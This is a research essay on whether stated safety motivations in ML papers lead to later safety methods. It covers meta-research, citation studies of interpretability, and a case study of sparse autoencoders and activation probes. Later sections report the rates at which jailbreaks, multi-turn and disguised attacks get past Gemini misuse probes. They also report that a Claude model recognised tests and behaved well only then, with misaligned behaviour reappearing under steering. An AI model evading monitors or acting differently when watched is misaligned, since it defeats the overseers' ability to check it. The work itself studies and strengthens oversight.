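Boriceanu, Creanga and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Afterlife of Future Work Statements in NLP Research*, used a language model to extract 72,070 suggestions for future work from 23,113 papers on language processing. They searched for later papers that might have taken up each suggestion, whether or not these cited the original, and had the model judge the abstracts. The model classed 50% of the suggestions as at least partly addressed, after a median of two years. Suray, Klemmer and colleagues (2024), in *How the Future Works at SOUPS*, manually checked 129 suggestions from a 2019 conference on the usability of security and privacy tools against 978 papers that cited the originals.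 They found that only eight suggestions (6%) had been both carried out and acknowledged.

The fields differ, but the two studies' definitions probably explain most of the gap. Suray and colleagues counted a later paper only if it showed that its authors knew of the suggestion. They often found papers on the same theme that didn't acknowledge it, and in one case two groups had independently done nearly the same study. Boriceanu and colleagues would count such papers. Their 50% therefore includes research that people would have done anyway, since researchers in an active field eventually try many obvious ideas.

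The language model's judgements are also uncertain. Two people checked 200 of them, and their agreement with each other was only 0.38 after correction for chance. Correcting for the errors that the stricter checker found lowers the 50% figure to about 37%.

Suggestions to apply a result to a practical task had the highest rate, 66%, compared with 45% for suggestions to fix a weakness. Boriceanu and colleagues think this is because applications are more concrete. If so, a paper that names a use for its result should have better prospects than one that mentions safety in passing. But defence against adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make a model fail) had the lowest rate of 14 themes, at 37%.

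### A follow-up study of safety motivations

Researchers could adapt the medical design to machine learning, starting with a random sample of all the papers the main conferences accepted in a given year. Searching for a word such as "safe" would find papers that emphasize a safety motivation but miss those that mention it less prominently. Searching medical papers for "breakthrough" has the same problem. The years 2019 to 2021 would be suitable, since even the newest of these papers is now about five years old. NeurIPS 2020 would need to be analyzed separately because it required impact statements.

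Coders would then read each paper in full and grade any safety motivation as a passing mention, a named use or a tested use. They must not know what became of the paper, because someone who knows that a method later became standard can easily read a vague sentence as an accurate forecast. Hiding authors, institutions and citation counts helps with human coders, but it helps less with language models, whose training data may include many later papers about the method.

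*Silent Revision* (2026), which measures undisclosed changes in AI developers' safety policies, shows how one researcher can code documents on this scale. The author fixed the coding rules in advance and used a Claude model to help code 710 commitments. The model repeated the work three times and recoded 249 disputed items blind. Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty. Models from one developer may make the same mistakes, so a study of safety motivations should also use human coders on a substantial part of the sample.

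A second team, which hasn't seen the grades, would trace each result through the five steps of follow-up and date each step. It would also record which steps the method had already reached by publication. Otherwise a company that publishes a method already used in its product would get credit for a prediction, as the vaccine newsletter did.

The tracers would also have to read system cards and published code, because conference papers seldom cover deployed systems. Silva and Oduro found that only 0.4% of safety papers audit a system. System cards and code are incomplete too. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) lists what developers typically fail to disclose for each of five types of safety claim.

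Dates make it possible to include papers of different ages. Suppose a study follows 100 papers, and 10 of them lead to a safety method within three years. Another 40 are only three years old, so the study can't follow them further. Of the other 50, 5 lead to a method in the next three years. Dividing 15 by 100 gives 15%, which is too low because it treats the 40 recent papers as failures. The Kaplan–Meier method, which Ineichen and colleagues used for their therapies, multiplies the chances of not succeeding in each period. In this example, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the estimated six-year rate is 19%.

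### Why the study needs a comparison group

If the study found that 10% of papers with a safety motivation led to safety methods, a reviewer would still need the rate for similar papers that never mention safety to know whether to give the motivation any weight. The motivation would carry no information if that rate were also 10%, but if it were only 1%, papers with a safety motivation would be ten times as likely to lead to safety methods.

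Neither medical study has a proper comparison group, so they can't show whether a promise in a leading journal makes a treatment more likely to succeed. Of the 101 clear promises, 5% led to a licensed treatment. Ineichen and colleagues followed therapies that they hadn't chosen for their promises, and 5% of those also led to an approved treatment. But the therapies in the second group had all reached animal testing, while many of the promises in the first may have been at an earlier stage. If so, the promising papers did as well from a worse starting point, and a promise may have been a good predictor of success.

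The machine learning study should pair each paper that has a safety motivation with one that doesn't, from the same conference and year, on a similar topic, and with the same kind of main result. The two papers should also match on industry authorship, because otherwise a difference between the groups could reflect who wrote the papers. In the collection behind *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, company papers average about 78 citations and university papers 22, and *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds a similar advantage for papers funded by large technology companies. The study should not match on later citations, because a safety motivation may lead to safety work partly by attracting readers.

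The partner papers name no safety purpose, so it is unclear what later work should count as fulfilling one. One solution is to judge both papers in a pair by the purpose that one of them names. If one paper on patterns inside a model proposes an alarm for false answers and its partner proposes no safety use, the tracers would check, for each paper, whether anyone used its result to build such an alarm. When a paper mentions safety only in passing and names no particular use, they could check whether anyone used either paper's result in any safety method.

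A difference between the groups would not prove that writing the motivation caused it, because people who mention safety may be more likely to continue with safety work anyway. This matters more to a conference deciding whether to require the statement from everyone than to a reviewer, who only needs to know whether the statement predicts later safety work.

### How many papers the study needs

Even a perfectly designed study would give an uncertain answer if it covered only 100 papers. The 2003 study found 5 licensed technologies among 101, or 4.95%. A 95% confidence interval contains every true rate *p* that is reasonably compatible with that result. With the Wilson method, which Entwistle and colleagues used, this means every *p* that satisfies

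|0.0495 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/101)

The square root is the typical chance error in a sample of 101 when the true rate is *p*. The inequality holds for *p* from 0.021 to 0.111, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%. The top of that range is about five times the bottom, a difference large enough to change a funder's decision.

Comparing two groups takes more papers. A study needs about 430 papers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 10% and 5% at the usual 5% significance level. In practice it would need more, because papers in the same line of work tend to succeed or fail together. For example, the three dendritic-cell papers in the cancer study provide little more information than one.

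A larger sample doesn't correct errors caused by a bad definition. Boriceanu and colleagues report a 50% rate from 72,070 suggestions. If the suggestions were independent, the chance error in that rate would be under half a percentage point, but their stricter reading lowered the rate by 13 points.

### Where medicine is a poor guide

Safety methods should be easier to put into use in machine learning than new drugs are in medicine, because they don't need a licence or years of trials. Rates of use could therefore be well above the 5% found in medicine even if the research is no better. Sueur (2026) points out in *The 5% Problem* that drugs can also miss approval for reasons such as lack of funding or manufacturing difficulties, which have few close parallels for a small piece of monitoring software.

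But a licence also requires evidence that a drug works, though that evidence is often incomplete. Nine of the 12 distinct approvals in the cancer study rested on a substitute measure, such as the time until a tumour grows, rather than on survival. A developer can deploy a safety method with no public evidence, so deployment is a weaker sign of benefit than approval.

Machine learning also moves faster than medicine. A 2008 study, reported by the blog Science-Based Medicine, examined treatments with very highly cited evidence of benefit. The median time from the first description of a treatment to the earliest highly cited paper showing its benefit was 24 years. Suggestions in language processing were taken up after a median of two years, although this is a much lower bar than highly cited evidence of benefit. Five years of follow-up may be enough to catch most uses of a machine learning paper,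 but a method can become obsolete in that time if developers change how they build models.

The hardest difference to deal with is that AI developers can keep even their successful uses of a method private. Medicine has unpublished results too. Ioannidis describes a university team that ran more than a hundred early drug trials for companies, which rarely allowed publication. But drug licences are public, so a follow-up study can at least find the successes. Developers' secrecy wouldn't necessarily bias the comparison between papers with and without safety motivations, because the ratio between the two groups' rates of use stays the same if developers hide the same share of uses in each. Researchers could check that assumption by giving developers a mixed list of methods from both groups and asking, in confidence, which ones they had tried.

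## Interpretability papers in language research and who builds on them

Until someone does such a follow-up study, citations are the main evidence of who uses research on how models work. The largest citation analysis, *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024), covers language processing. It uses a citation graph and a survey to test critics' complaint that interpretability research offers little practical guidance and so has little effect on how people build models.

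They studied "interpretability and analysis", a category that covers any paper aiming for a deeper understanding of how language systems behave or work inside. It is very close to what earlier sections called analysis papers, and includes tests for stereotypes as well as studies of single components of a model.

### The citation graph

Mosbach and colleagues built a citation graph starting from 9,248 papers published from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, the two leading conferences on language processing. They used Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers, to add the papers that these cite and the papers that cite them. The resulting graph has 185,384 papers connected by 786,376 citations.

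Authors submit each paper to a track, or topic area, so conference records show which papers count as analysis. There were 477, which made analysis the sixth largest track. For papers published elsewhere, the researchers trained a classifier to predict the track from the title and abstract. It often picked the wrong track, and its F1 score, which penalises both missed papers and false alarms, was 0.61 out of 1. However, many of the errors were papers that could have gone to either the predicted track or the actual one.

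The classifier was better at separating analysis papers from the rest. It recognised 82 of the 105 analysis papers (78%) that survey respondents had suggested. Its labels matched human labels on 488 of 556 other papers (88%), mainly because most of those were not analysis papers. Every paper it labelled as analysis in that set was labelled correctly, but it found only 42% of the set's analysis papers.

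Mosbach and colleagues think these errors make their positive results conservative. But the errors also make analysis papers appear to be cited more from outside their subfield than they are, because when the classifier misses an analysis paper, that paper's citations to other analysis papers are counted as outside citations.

They repeated the count using only ACL and EMNLP papers, whose tracks they already knew, so this result doesn't depend on the classifier. Analysis papers received 2,283 citations from within the two conferences. Of these, 846 (37.1%) came from other analysis papers and about 63% came from other subfields.

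### Interest from other subfields

Tracks at these conferences normally get most of their citations from outside the track, and analysis ranks near the middle by share of outside citations. Analysis papers are only about 7% of the conference papers with a known track but supply 37% of the citations to analysis papers, so an average analysis paper cites the subfield roughly eight times as often as an average paper from another track. Citation rates also vary among the other tracks. In the track on large language models, 11.2% of references to other papers at the two conferences went to analysis papers, compared with 1.3% in the track on sentiment analysis, the study of opinions in text.

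Mosbach and colleagues compared different tracks using the citation success index, which is the chance that a random paper from one group has more citations than a random paper from another group published in the same year. They didn't compare total citations because a few papers receive most of them. Suppose three analysis papers have 2, 10 and 30 citations, and three translation papers have 1, 5 and 400. The analysis paper has more citations in five of the nine possible pairs, so the index is 56%, even though the translation papers have almost ten times as many citations in total.

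The actual figure for 2023 was 57.1% against machine translation. This is a modest lead over the 50% that would mean no difference, or about four wins for every three losses. Only the ethics and large language model tracks did better than the analysis track that year.

Betweenness centrality measures how often a paper lies on the shortest route between two others in the graph. For example, a graph might contain two linked papers about translation, A and B, two linked papers about dialogue, D and E, and a fifth paper, C, that is linked to all four. The other four papers form six pairs. A and B connect directly, as do D and E, but the shortest route between the papers in each of the remaining four pairs runs through C, and no other paper lies between any pair.

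Among papers since 2020, the median analysis paper had a centrality of 1.23 × 10⁻⁷, the second highest of any track after large language models, at 1.95 × 10⁻⁷. The values are tiny because a large graph has so many routes. Mosbach and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that analysis connects different parts of the field. That seems fair, but a paper can connect them partly by citing widely itself, which doesn't show whether anyone used its findings.

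Both measures treat all citations alike. They establish that other researchers know about analysis papers, which is only the first step of follow-up.

### Background citations and new methods

Semantic Scholar also labels each citation as background, method or comparison of results. If a translation paper's introduction cites an earlier paper for the finding that certain layers of a model store grammar, that is a background citation. If the translation paper uses the earlier paper's procedure to inspect its own model, that is a method citation.

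The most cited analysis papers are cited most often as background, then for their methods, and least often to compare results. The most cited papers in the field as a whole are cited most often for their methods. The difference is partly because the overall list includes papers that introduced models or datasets other researchers can use directly, such as BART, a language model, and HotpotQA, a set of test questions. A finding about how models work may change what somebody decides to build, yet the paper may be cited only as background.

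A separate label, "highly influential", marks citations where the earlier paper appears to have mattered a good deal to the later one. If a new technique for removing stereotypes is designed around an existing stereotype test, the citation of that test would naturally qualify, but a passing reference in a list of related work would not. Mosbach and colleagues took the ten most cited analysis papers and found 456 papers outside the subfield with a highly influential citation to at least one of them. Two of the researchers coded these 456 papers by title and abstract and found that over a third proposed new methods.

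This is good evidence that analysis sometimes affects how people build things. It is weaker evidence about a typical analysis paper, because all 456 papers trace back to ten of the most successful ones. An abstract also can't show whether a new method works because of the earlier finding or whether it beats a simpler alternative.

The researchers also did not report how many of the new methods had a safety purpose. Some of the methods they mention are meant to reduce bias, which many people would count as safety work in a broad sense. Others are for in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its instructions. These methods draw on an analysis of what those examples contribute, and their main purpose is to improve performance.

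Mosbach and colleagues also examined the 50 most cited papers outside analysis and found that 22 had a highly influential citation to an analysis paper. They conclude that the field's most influential work acknowledges analysis findings but probably isn't driven by them.

The conclusion is plausible, but 22 of 50 is a substantial minority, and there is no equivalent figure for another subfield. If only ten of the 50 papers drew heavily on translation research, analysis would look rather successful by comparison. Timing may also matter, since HotpotQA dates from 2018, two years before the conferences gave analysis its own track, and had less of this research to draw on.

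Two of the researchers, Mosbach and Geva, later joined Orgad and colleagues, whose summary calls the impact found in 2024 "predominantly conceptual", a more restrained description than the original paper's "great impact". The intent labels support the later wording for the most cited analysis papers. But conceptual influence doesn't always stay conceptual, since many of the 456 papers turned an idea into a method.

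### What researchers said in the survey

Between March and June 2024, 138 people answered the survey, and 61% of them didn't work on analysis. They could select several ways in which it influenced their own work:

| Influence | Work on analysis | Work on other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Gives them research ideas | 91% | 60% |
| Changes their view of what models can and can't do | 77% | 65% |
| Helps them explain their own results | 64% | 59% |

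Only nine respondents (6.5%) reported no influence. The survey can capture influence that citation data miss, because a researcher can get an idea from a paper and never cite it. But people interested in the subject are more likely to complete a survey about it, so the percentages reporting influence are probably too high for the field as a whole.

72% of respondents called analysis very important for work on bias and social effects, and 63% said the same for work on reasoning and factual accuracy. Engineering large language models came last of the five areas, with about 22% calling analysis very important for it, 47% somewhat important and 31% unimportant. This is discouraging because the people who engineer large models are the ones who would have to adopt a safety method. However, few of them can have taken part, since the respondents included 27 researchers in industry and one practitioner,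 compared with 57 PhD students.

One question in the survey gives direct evidence of how language researchers think about safety. Respondents said whether analysis was important and could choose from a list of reasons, including "Developing safety mechanisms". The most popular reasons were understanding what models can and can't do (90%), explaining models to users (66%), making models more trustworthy (59%) and improving their capabilities (50%). Safety mechanisms weren't among the top four, so at most half of the respondents chose them.

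Respondents also judged whether the previous five years of progress would have happened without analysis. Most agreed that progress would have been slower, but not that it would have been impossible. Their answers are a rough estimate of how much difference the subfield made. People who worked on analysis or read a lot of it gave it less credit than others did. They may know its limits better. Mosbach and colleagues suggest another explanation, that specialists have the average paper in mind while outsiders mostly come across the best ones. If so, a reviewer assessing an ordinary analysis paper should give more weight to the specialists.

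One respondent objected that the questions covered only whether analysis was useful, not whether it was a better use of limited time and money than the alternatives. This is a serious objection for anyone deciding what to fund. Of the 138 respondents, 133 called analysis important, but almost any active subfield would probably be judged useful by the same standard.

### Why these results don't settle the question for safety

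Mosbach and colleagues set out to measure influence on language research and deliberately left out effects on other fields, on policy and on users' trust. A paper that led only to a better translation system would count as a success, but the citation graph might not show that a paper had helped a company decide not to release a model.

Their choice of conferences matters more for a question about safety than for their own. They left out papers published at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and they note that a lot of work in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, first appeared in posts on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum or on company sites such as Anthropic's. Researchers worried about advanced AI run or use many of these outlets, so the graph probably misses much of the interpretability work with the most explicit safety motivations. Some of that work does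 appear in the survey answers, because respondents could name any work that had influenced them.

It is hard to guess whether including that work would make the record look better or worse. Its authors may care more about safety applications, but there is little evidence for such applications. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, describes the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer as "largely untested". One question it raises is whether people could detect deception or dangerous capabilities just as well without looking inside the model.

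The study is also getting old. Its conference papers end in 2023, and the newest had been out for only months when the survey began. Annual output in the analysis track rose from 90 papers in 2020 to 160 in 2023, so much of the sample had little time to influence anyone. Mosbach and colleagues caution that their results can't show the impact of the interpretability work that was current when they wrote. The results also can't show the impact of work on the models of 2026.

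### Other studies of citations and influence

In *A Causal Inference Approach for Quantifying Research Impact*, Ochiai and Matsuo (2025) tried to estimate what would have happened without a given line of research. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. If papers on a topic increased by 60% while other papers increased by 40%, the simplest version of the method would attribute the extra 20 percentage points to the topic.

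They applied this to six areas of AI and estimated an average effect of 16.35% for deep learning and 5.26% for interpretability, a ratio of 3.1. In language processing alone, the estimates were 35.31% and 4.09%, a ratio of almost nine. The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends, and most areas failed a test of that assumption for deep learning. The data also end in 2020. More fundamentally, the deep learning figures describe growth in publication counts, so the comparison may reflect a topic's popularity more than what people did with the results.

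Citations to safety papers go disproportionately to a few companies. In the collection behind *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each have far more citations for their safety and reliability papers than any of the six universities. A single paper can change these totals a lot. The data lacked the citations to one OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000. All of OpenAI's papers in the collection had 17,709 combined. The researchers also excluded system cards, so their figures can't show whether the companies apply the research they publish.

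A paper's reputation and the state of its code may affect who builds on it. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared 31 safety benchmarks for language models, released between late 2022 and late 2024, with 382 other papers on the same topics. They spent more than 220 hours trying to run the code, and only 39% of the benchmarks worked without changes.

Chu and colleagues found that benchmarks with code that worked immediately had more citations for their age, as did those by prominent authors. Standard measures of code quality made no detectable difference. The study used citations as a stand-in for adoption, so it can't show who ran a benchmark. But if the pattern is real, some safety papers go unused for reasons unrelated to the merit of the idea, and a fair comparison of papers with and without safety motivations would need to account for whether their code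 works.

Research also spreads through personal contact. Roytburg and Miller studied who writes papers together, partly because they consider citations a noisy signal of how people receive an idea. Across 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics, 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same community. About 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two communities. A method from one community may therefore reach the other only through a few people.

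None of these studies checks whether research is cited in a developer's own documents, and no study published by December 2026 appears to have done so for interpretability or safety papers. *Model Maps* (2026), which traces the ancestry of AI models, uses the closest method. It starts from a developer's technical report, finds the paper behind each model or dataset the report cites, and records the evidence for each dependency. When a report alludes to a model or dataset without naming it, *Model Maps* enters "Unknown" and traces no further.

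Researchers could trace safety methods in the same way, starting from the safeguards and tests in a system card. They would learn which papers developers credit and could check whether those papers mentioned the eventual use. But a search that starts from methods in use would miss every paper that didn't lead to one, so calculating a rate would still require a random sample of papers.

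## Sparse autoencoders and activation probes

Tracing a single line of work can show how far its results got and where they stopped, which citation counts can't. Sparse autoencoders and activation probes are interpretability tools that researchers recommended for monitoring a model's internals for dangerous behaviour. Google DeepMind now uses activation probes to detect misuse of its Gemini models, but it has scaled back its research on sparse autoencoders.

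### How a probe works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses these activations to estimate whether the text has some property, such as being a request for help with a cyberattack.

To build a probe, researchers collect texts that have the property and texts that don't, run the model on them, and save the activations from a chosen layer. They then fit one weight for each number in the list. For a list of activations *x*, the simplest probe computes

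*p* = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*)

The term *w* · *x* is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight. The constant *b* shifts this sum, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*) turns the result into a probability. Fitting the probe changes only *w* and *b*, not the model.

Suppose the list of activations had three numbers instead of thousands, and training produced the weights (1.5, −1, 0.5) and *b* = −2. A request with activations (2, 0, 1) gets a total of 3 + 0 + 0.5 − 2 = 1.5, which is a probability of 82%. A request with activations (0.5, 1, 1) gets a total of −1.75, which is a probability of 15%. If the developer sets the alarm at 50%, it goes off only for the first request.

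A probe can find only what its labels describe. It won't reveal a danger that nobody thought to collect examples of.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Neurons, the units that each produce one number in the list, can be examined without labels, but a single neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* reports that one neuron in a small language model was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more features than it has neurons and that each feature is a pattern across many neurons.

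A sparse autoencoder is a second, much smaller network that tries to recover those patterns. It re-expresses a list of activations as a sum of many possible features, of which only a few are active at once. In the version by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, it first computes how strongly each feature is present and then rebuilds the activations:

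*c* = ReLU(*Mx* + *b*)

*x̂* = *c*₁*f*₁ + *c*₂*f*₂ + *c*₃*f*₃ + …

Each row of the table of numbers *M* is one feature *f*. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which switches off the features that don't match. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + α(*c*₁ + *c*₂ + *c*₃ + …)

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second penalizes feature strengths, which pushes most of them to zero, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

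A toy case with three features and only two neurons shows how this can work. Let the features be (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are evenly spaced around a circle, and let *b* be zero. If only the first feature is present, with strength 2, the activations are (2, 0). Their dot products with the three features are 2, −1 and −1, ReLU sets the negative values to zero, and the autoencoder recovers the first feature exactly. But if the first two features are both present with strength 2, the activations are (1, 1.74), and the autoencoder estimates each at about half its true strength. The method therefore relies on few features being present at a time.

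A sparse autoencoder learns features without labels, so the features have to be named afterwards. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues had GPT-4 describe each feature from texts on which it was active. A language model then used the description to predict the feature's activity on other texts, and the feature's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. The features scored better on average than those from older methods, but the first five in one layer ranged from −0.11 to 0.57, so some of the names were nearly useless. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an online response to later work, warns that such names can give a false sense of security. Anthropic's "Golden Gate Bridge" feature fits its name when it is strongly active, but most of the text that activates it has nothing to do with the bridge.

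### The stated purposes of the founding papers

Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, which studied image classifiers. They wanted to "better understand the roles and dynamics of the intermediate layers" and to diagnose problems in training. They compared probes to thermometers placed throughout a model. In one demonstration, they trained a 128-layer network with a shortcut past the first half. Training succeeded, but probes showed that the first half was doing nothing useful.

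The paper doesn't mention safety. It is less clear whether it has a safety motivation in the sense used here, because that definition includes making AI more transparent, and the paper opens by observing that neural networks have a reputation for being black boxes. A lenient reader would call this a passing mention, but it seems more accurate to say that the paper offers engineers a debugging tool.

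The autoencoder papers are much more explicit about their safety motivations. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues begin with the risks of AI, including that future systems might deceive people, and present interpretability as a way to reduce these risks. In the abstract, they hope for "greater model transparency and steerability". In the conclusion, they refer to enumerative safety, the goal of listing all of a model's features and checking that none is dangerous.

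A few weeks later, Anthropic published similar work, *Towards Monosemanticity*, in which Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) extracted features from a one-layer language model. The company said in its announcement that it hoped this would eventually allow it to "monitor and steer model behavior from the inside" and that the next main obstacle was engineering rather than science. By May 2024 Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, had extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The paper's abstract describes an earlier worry that the method might not scale and would therefore be "unable to practically contribute to AI safety".

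The two announcements list monitoring and steering as uses, but neither specifies what a developer would monitor for or how well it would have to work. If stated motivation predicted safety work, autoencoders should have reached products before activation probes.

### Autoencoders against simpler methods

For more than a year, researchers mostly judged autoencoders by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activations with a given number of features. That is easy to measure and improve, but it doesn't show whether an autoencoder is useful in practice. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing autoencoders on the practical task of detecting when a user wants help with something harmful, even if the request includes a jailbreak (a trick in the wording meant to get past a model's refusals).

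They expected autoencoders to have an advantage on jailbreaks missing from the training data. An ordinary probe uses every activation and can pick up accidental patterns in its examples. They reasoned that a classifier restricted to a few meaningful features should be less likely to do so. They trained both kinds on about 4,000 requests and tested them on 3,850 others that had new jailbreaks and came from new sources.

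The ordinary probe scored 0.999 on the new requests, where 1 means it always ranks a harmful request above a harmless one and 0.5 is guessing. A classifier using a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. With about 20 features, it handled familiar kinds of request well but did distinctly worse on the new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed about half the gap.

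The cause is uncertain. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would struggle. The autoencoders also lost relevant information, which was part of the cause. Ordinary probes scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new requests when the team trained them on the activations rebuilt by the autoencoders instead of the originals.

The comparison was also slightly unfair to autoencoders, because they had revealed a flaw in the data that the team corrected before the final test. The harmless examples included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions. Without the correction, the ordinary probe might have learned to look for question marks.

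One task could have been a bad choice. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 datasets on subjects from grammar to news headlines. For each dataset, they picked whichever of five ordinary methods did best on a set of practice examples, then checked whether adding an autoencoder to the choices improved results on the final test. With plenty of data, they picked the autoencoder for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Autoencoders also gave no meaningful overall advantage when data were scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabelled.

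They also did badly when the test examples differed from the training examples. For example, a single feature recognised English sentences containing the phrase "living room" almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99. Its score fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French, because it had detected the English words rather than the idea of a living room.

Anthropic researchers had earlier found that autoencoders had a small advantage in detecting misuse of biology. Kantamneni and colleagues looked for an explanation in how the classifiers read each text. Their own had used only the last token, whereas Anthropic's had used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text. When they copied Anthropic's method on 60 datasets, the share on which autoencoders won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when they also let ordinary probes learn which tokens to focus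 on. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that promising results for autoencoders repeatedly disappeared once the researchers had found a strong alternative.

The same senior researcher worked on both sets of negative results, so they aren't independent. Classification is also only one possible use of an autoencoder, and Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that it measures usefulness only indirectly. But *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports a more basic problem. In tests on artificial data with known features, autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

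Meanwhile, the literature on autoencoders kept growing. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs from October 2023 to December 2024. Each built on earlier work, so each counted as follow-up at the first step. Newer designs did slightly better on the practical tasks, but the trend was too weak to distinguish from chance. Someone counting only citations would have seen a thriving line of safety research and missed the lack of clear improvement on these tasks.

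### Audits and DeepMind's change of strategy

Autoencoders have done better when nobody knows in advance what to look for. In one exercise, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and asked other researchers, who didn't know the goal, to find it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 statement by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, lists extracting a hidden goal among autoencoders' successes. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) recommends this use in its title. A planted goal makes a good test because the organisers know the right answer, but it may be easier to find than one a model acquires by accident.

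Interpretability also played a part in Anthropic's audit of a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, before its release. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one.

Anthropic's researchers dealt with this by using a steering vector. To make one, researchers run a model on two prompts that differ in a single respect, here whether the situation seems to be a test, and subtract one set of activations from the other. The difference approximates the model's representation of being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted this vector from the activations during the tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%.

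The 8% figure is rough. Changing a model's activations can have side effects, and the DeepMind team considers it a core difficulty to show that a change in behaviour comes from the model no longer recognising the test. Still, the audit gave Anthropic information its ordinary tests had missed. The DeepMind team's account shows that the audit happened before release, but not whether the result influenced the decision to release the model, so it is unclear whether steering counts as deployed.

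The DeepMind team reports that autoencoders did no better than steering in this audit, and that the best steering vector came from one pair of prompts. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) uses the same case to explain why Nanda's team at DeepMind changed course. The team had hoped to reverse-engineer models almost completely. It now starts from a problem that matters for safety, picks a measurable task as a proxy, and tries the simplest methods first, moving to more complicated ones only if those fail.

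The team spent much of 2024 on autoencoders and thinks it would have learned faster by trying them on practical tasks instead of improving their reconstruction accuracy. In the terms used here, it went from the first step to work on large models and only later came back to the third step, the comparison with simpler alternatives. It reduced its autoencoder research because the benefits didn't seem to justify the investment, but kept autoencoders as a tool for exploration.

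### Probes in Gemini

The tests that counted against autoencoders also drew attention to probes. Smith and colleagues were surprised by how well their simple probes worked and suggested that developers could use them for monitoring that takes little compute. Ten months later, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) described how Google DeepMind had used probes to monitor for requests related to cyberattacks.

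A developer can instead have a second language model read every request, but that may double the cost of running the service if the second model is as capable as the first. A probe adds almost nothing to the cost because Gemini has already computed the activations.

The near-perfect laboratory result didn't carry over to realistic conditions. The simplest probe gives each token a score and takes the average, which fails when a short attack sits inside a long document. Suppose ten tokens of an attack each score 5 and the other 990 tokens of a prompt each score −1. The average is −0.94, so the prompt looks harmless. Kramár and colleagues therefore moved a window of ten tokens along the prompt, calculated a weighted average for each position of the window, and used the highest:

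score = max over *t* of (Σ α*ⱼv*ⱼ / Σ α*ⱼ*)

Here *v*ⱼ is the score of token *j*, α*ⱼ* is a weight the probe learns to assign to it, and both sums run over the ten tokens ending at position *t*. In the example, the window that covers the attack would score 5. Using a maximum is risky because a long prompt offers many chances for a false alarm. Another of the team's designs, which used the single highest-scoring token, flagged 44% of harmless long prompts.

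They compared their probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper version of Gemini, which they instructed to classify the same requests. In the table below, "selected probe" refers to the windowed design.

| Error | Simple average probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
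| Attacks in long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks with known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks disguised by Gemini 2.5 Pro missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Overall error, weighted | 6.2% | 2.6% | 2.0% |

False alarms on ordinary requests count most in the weighting, because ordinary requests vastly outnumber attacks. By this measure the selected probe performs nearly as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Kramár and colleagues also combined the two, using the probe for clear cases and the language model for the rest, about 8%. The combination had a lower error than either alone, although the margins of uncertainty overlap.

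Probes have therefore reached all five steps. Researchers developed them into a safety method, tested them against alternatives, and tried them on a leading model. Google DeepMind confirms that the findings informed probes in versions of Gemini that the public uses. But the selected probe missed more than 40% of the disguised attacks, and Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques don't do much to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

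The probe's ability to learn which tokens matter comes from a method that Kantamneni and colleagues had devised as a fair comparison for autoencoders. Their paper, which was meant to evaluate one safety tool, thus supplied part of another. Joshua Engels and Neel Nanda worked on both papers, so the idea could have reached the second paper through them as well as through a citation.

### Probes in Claude

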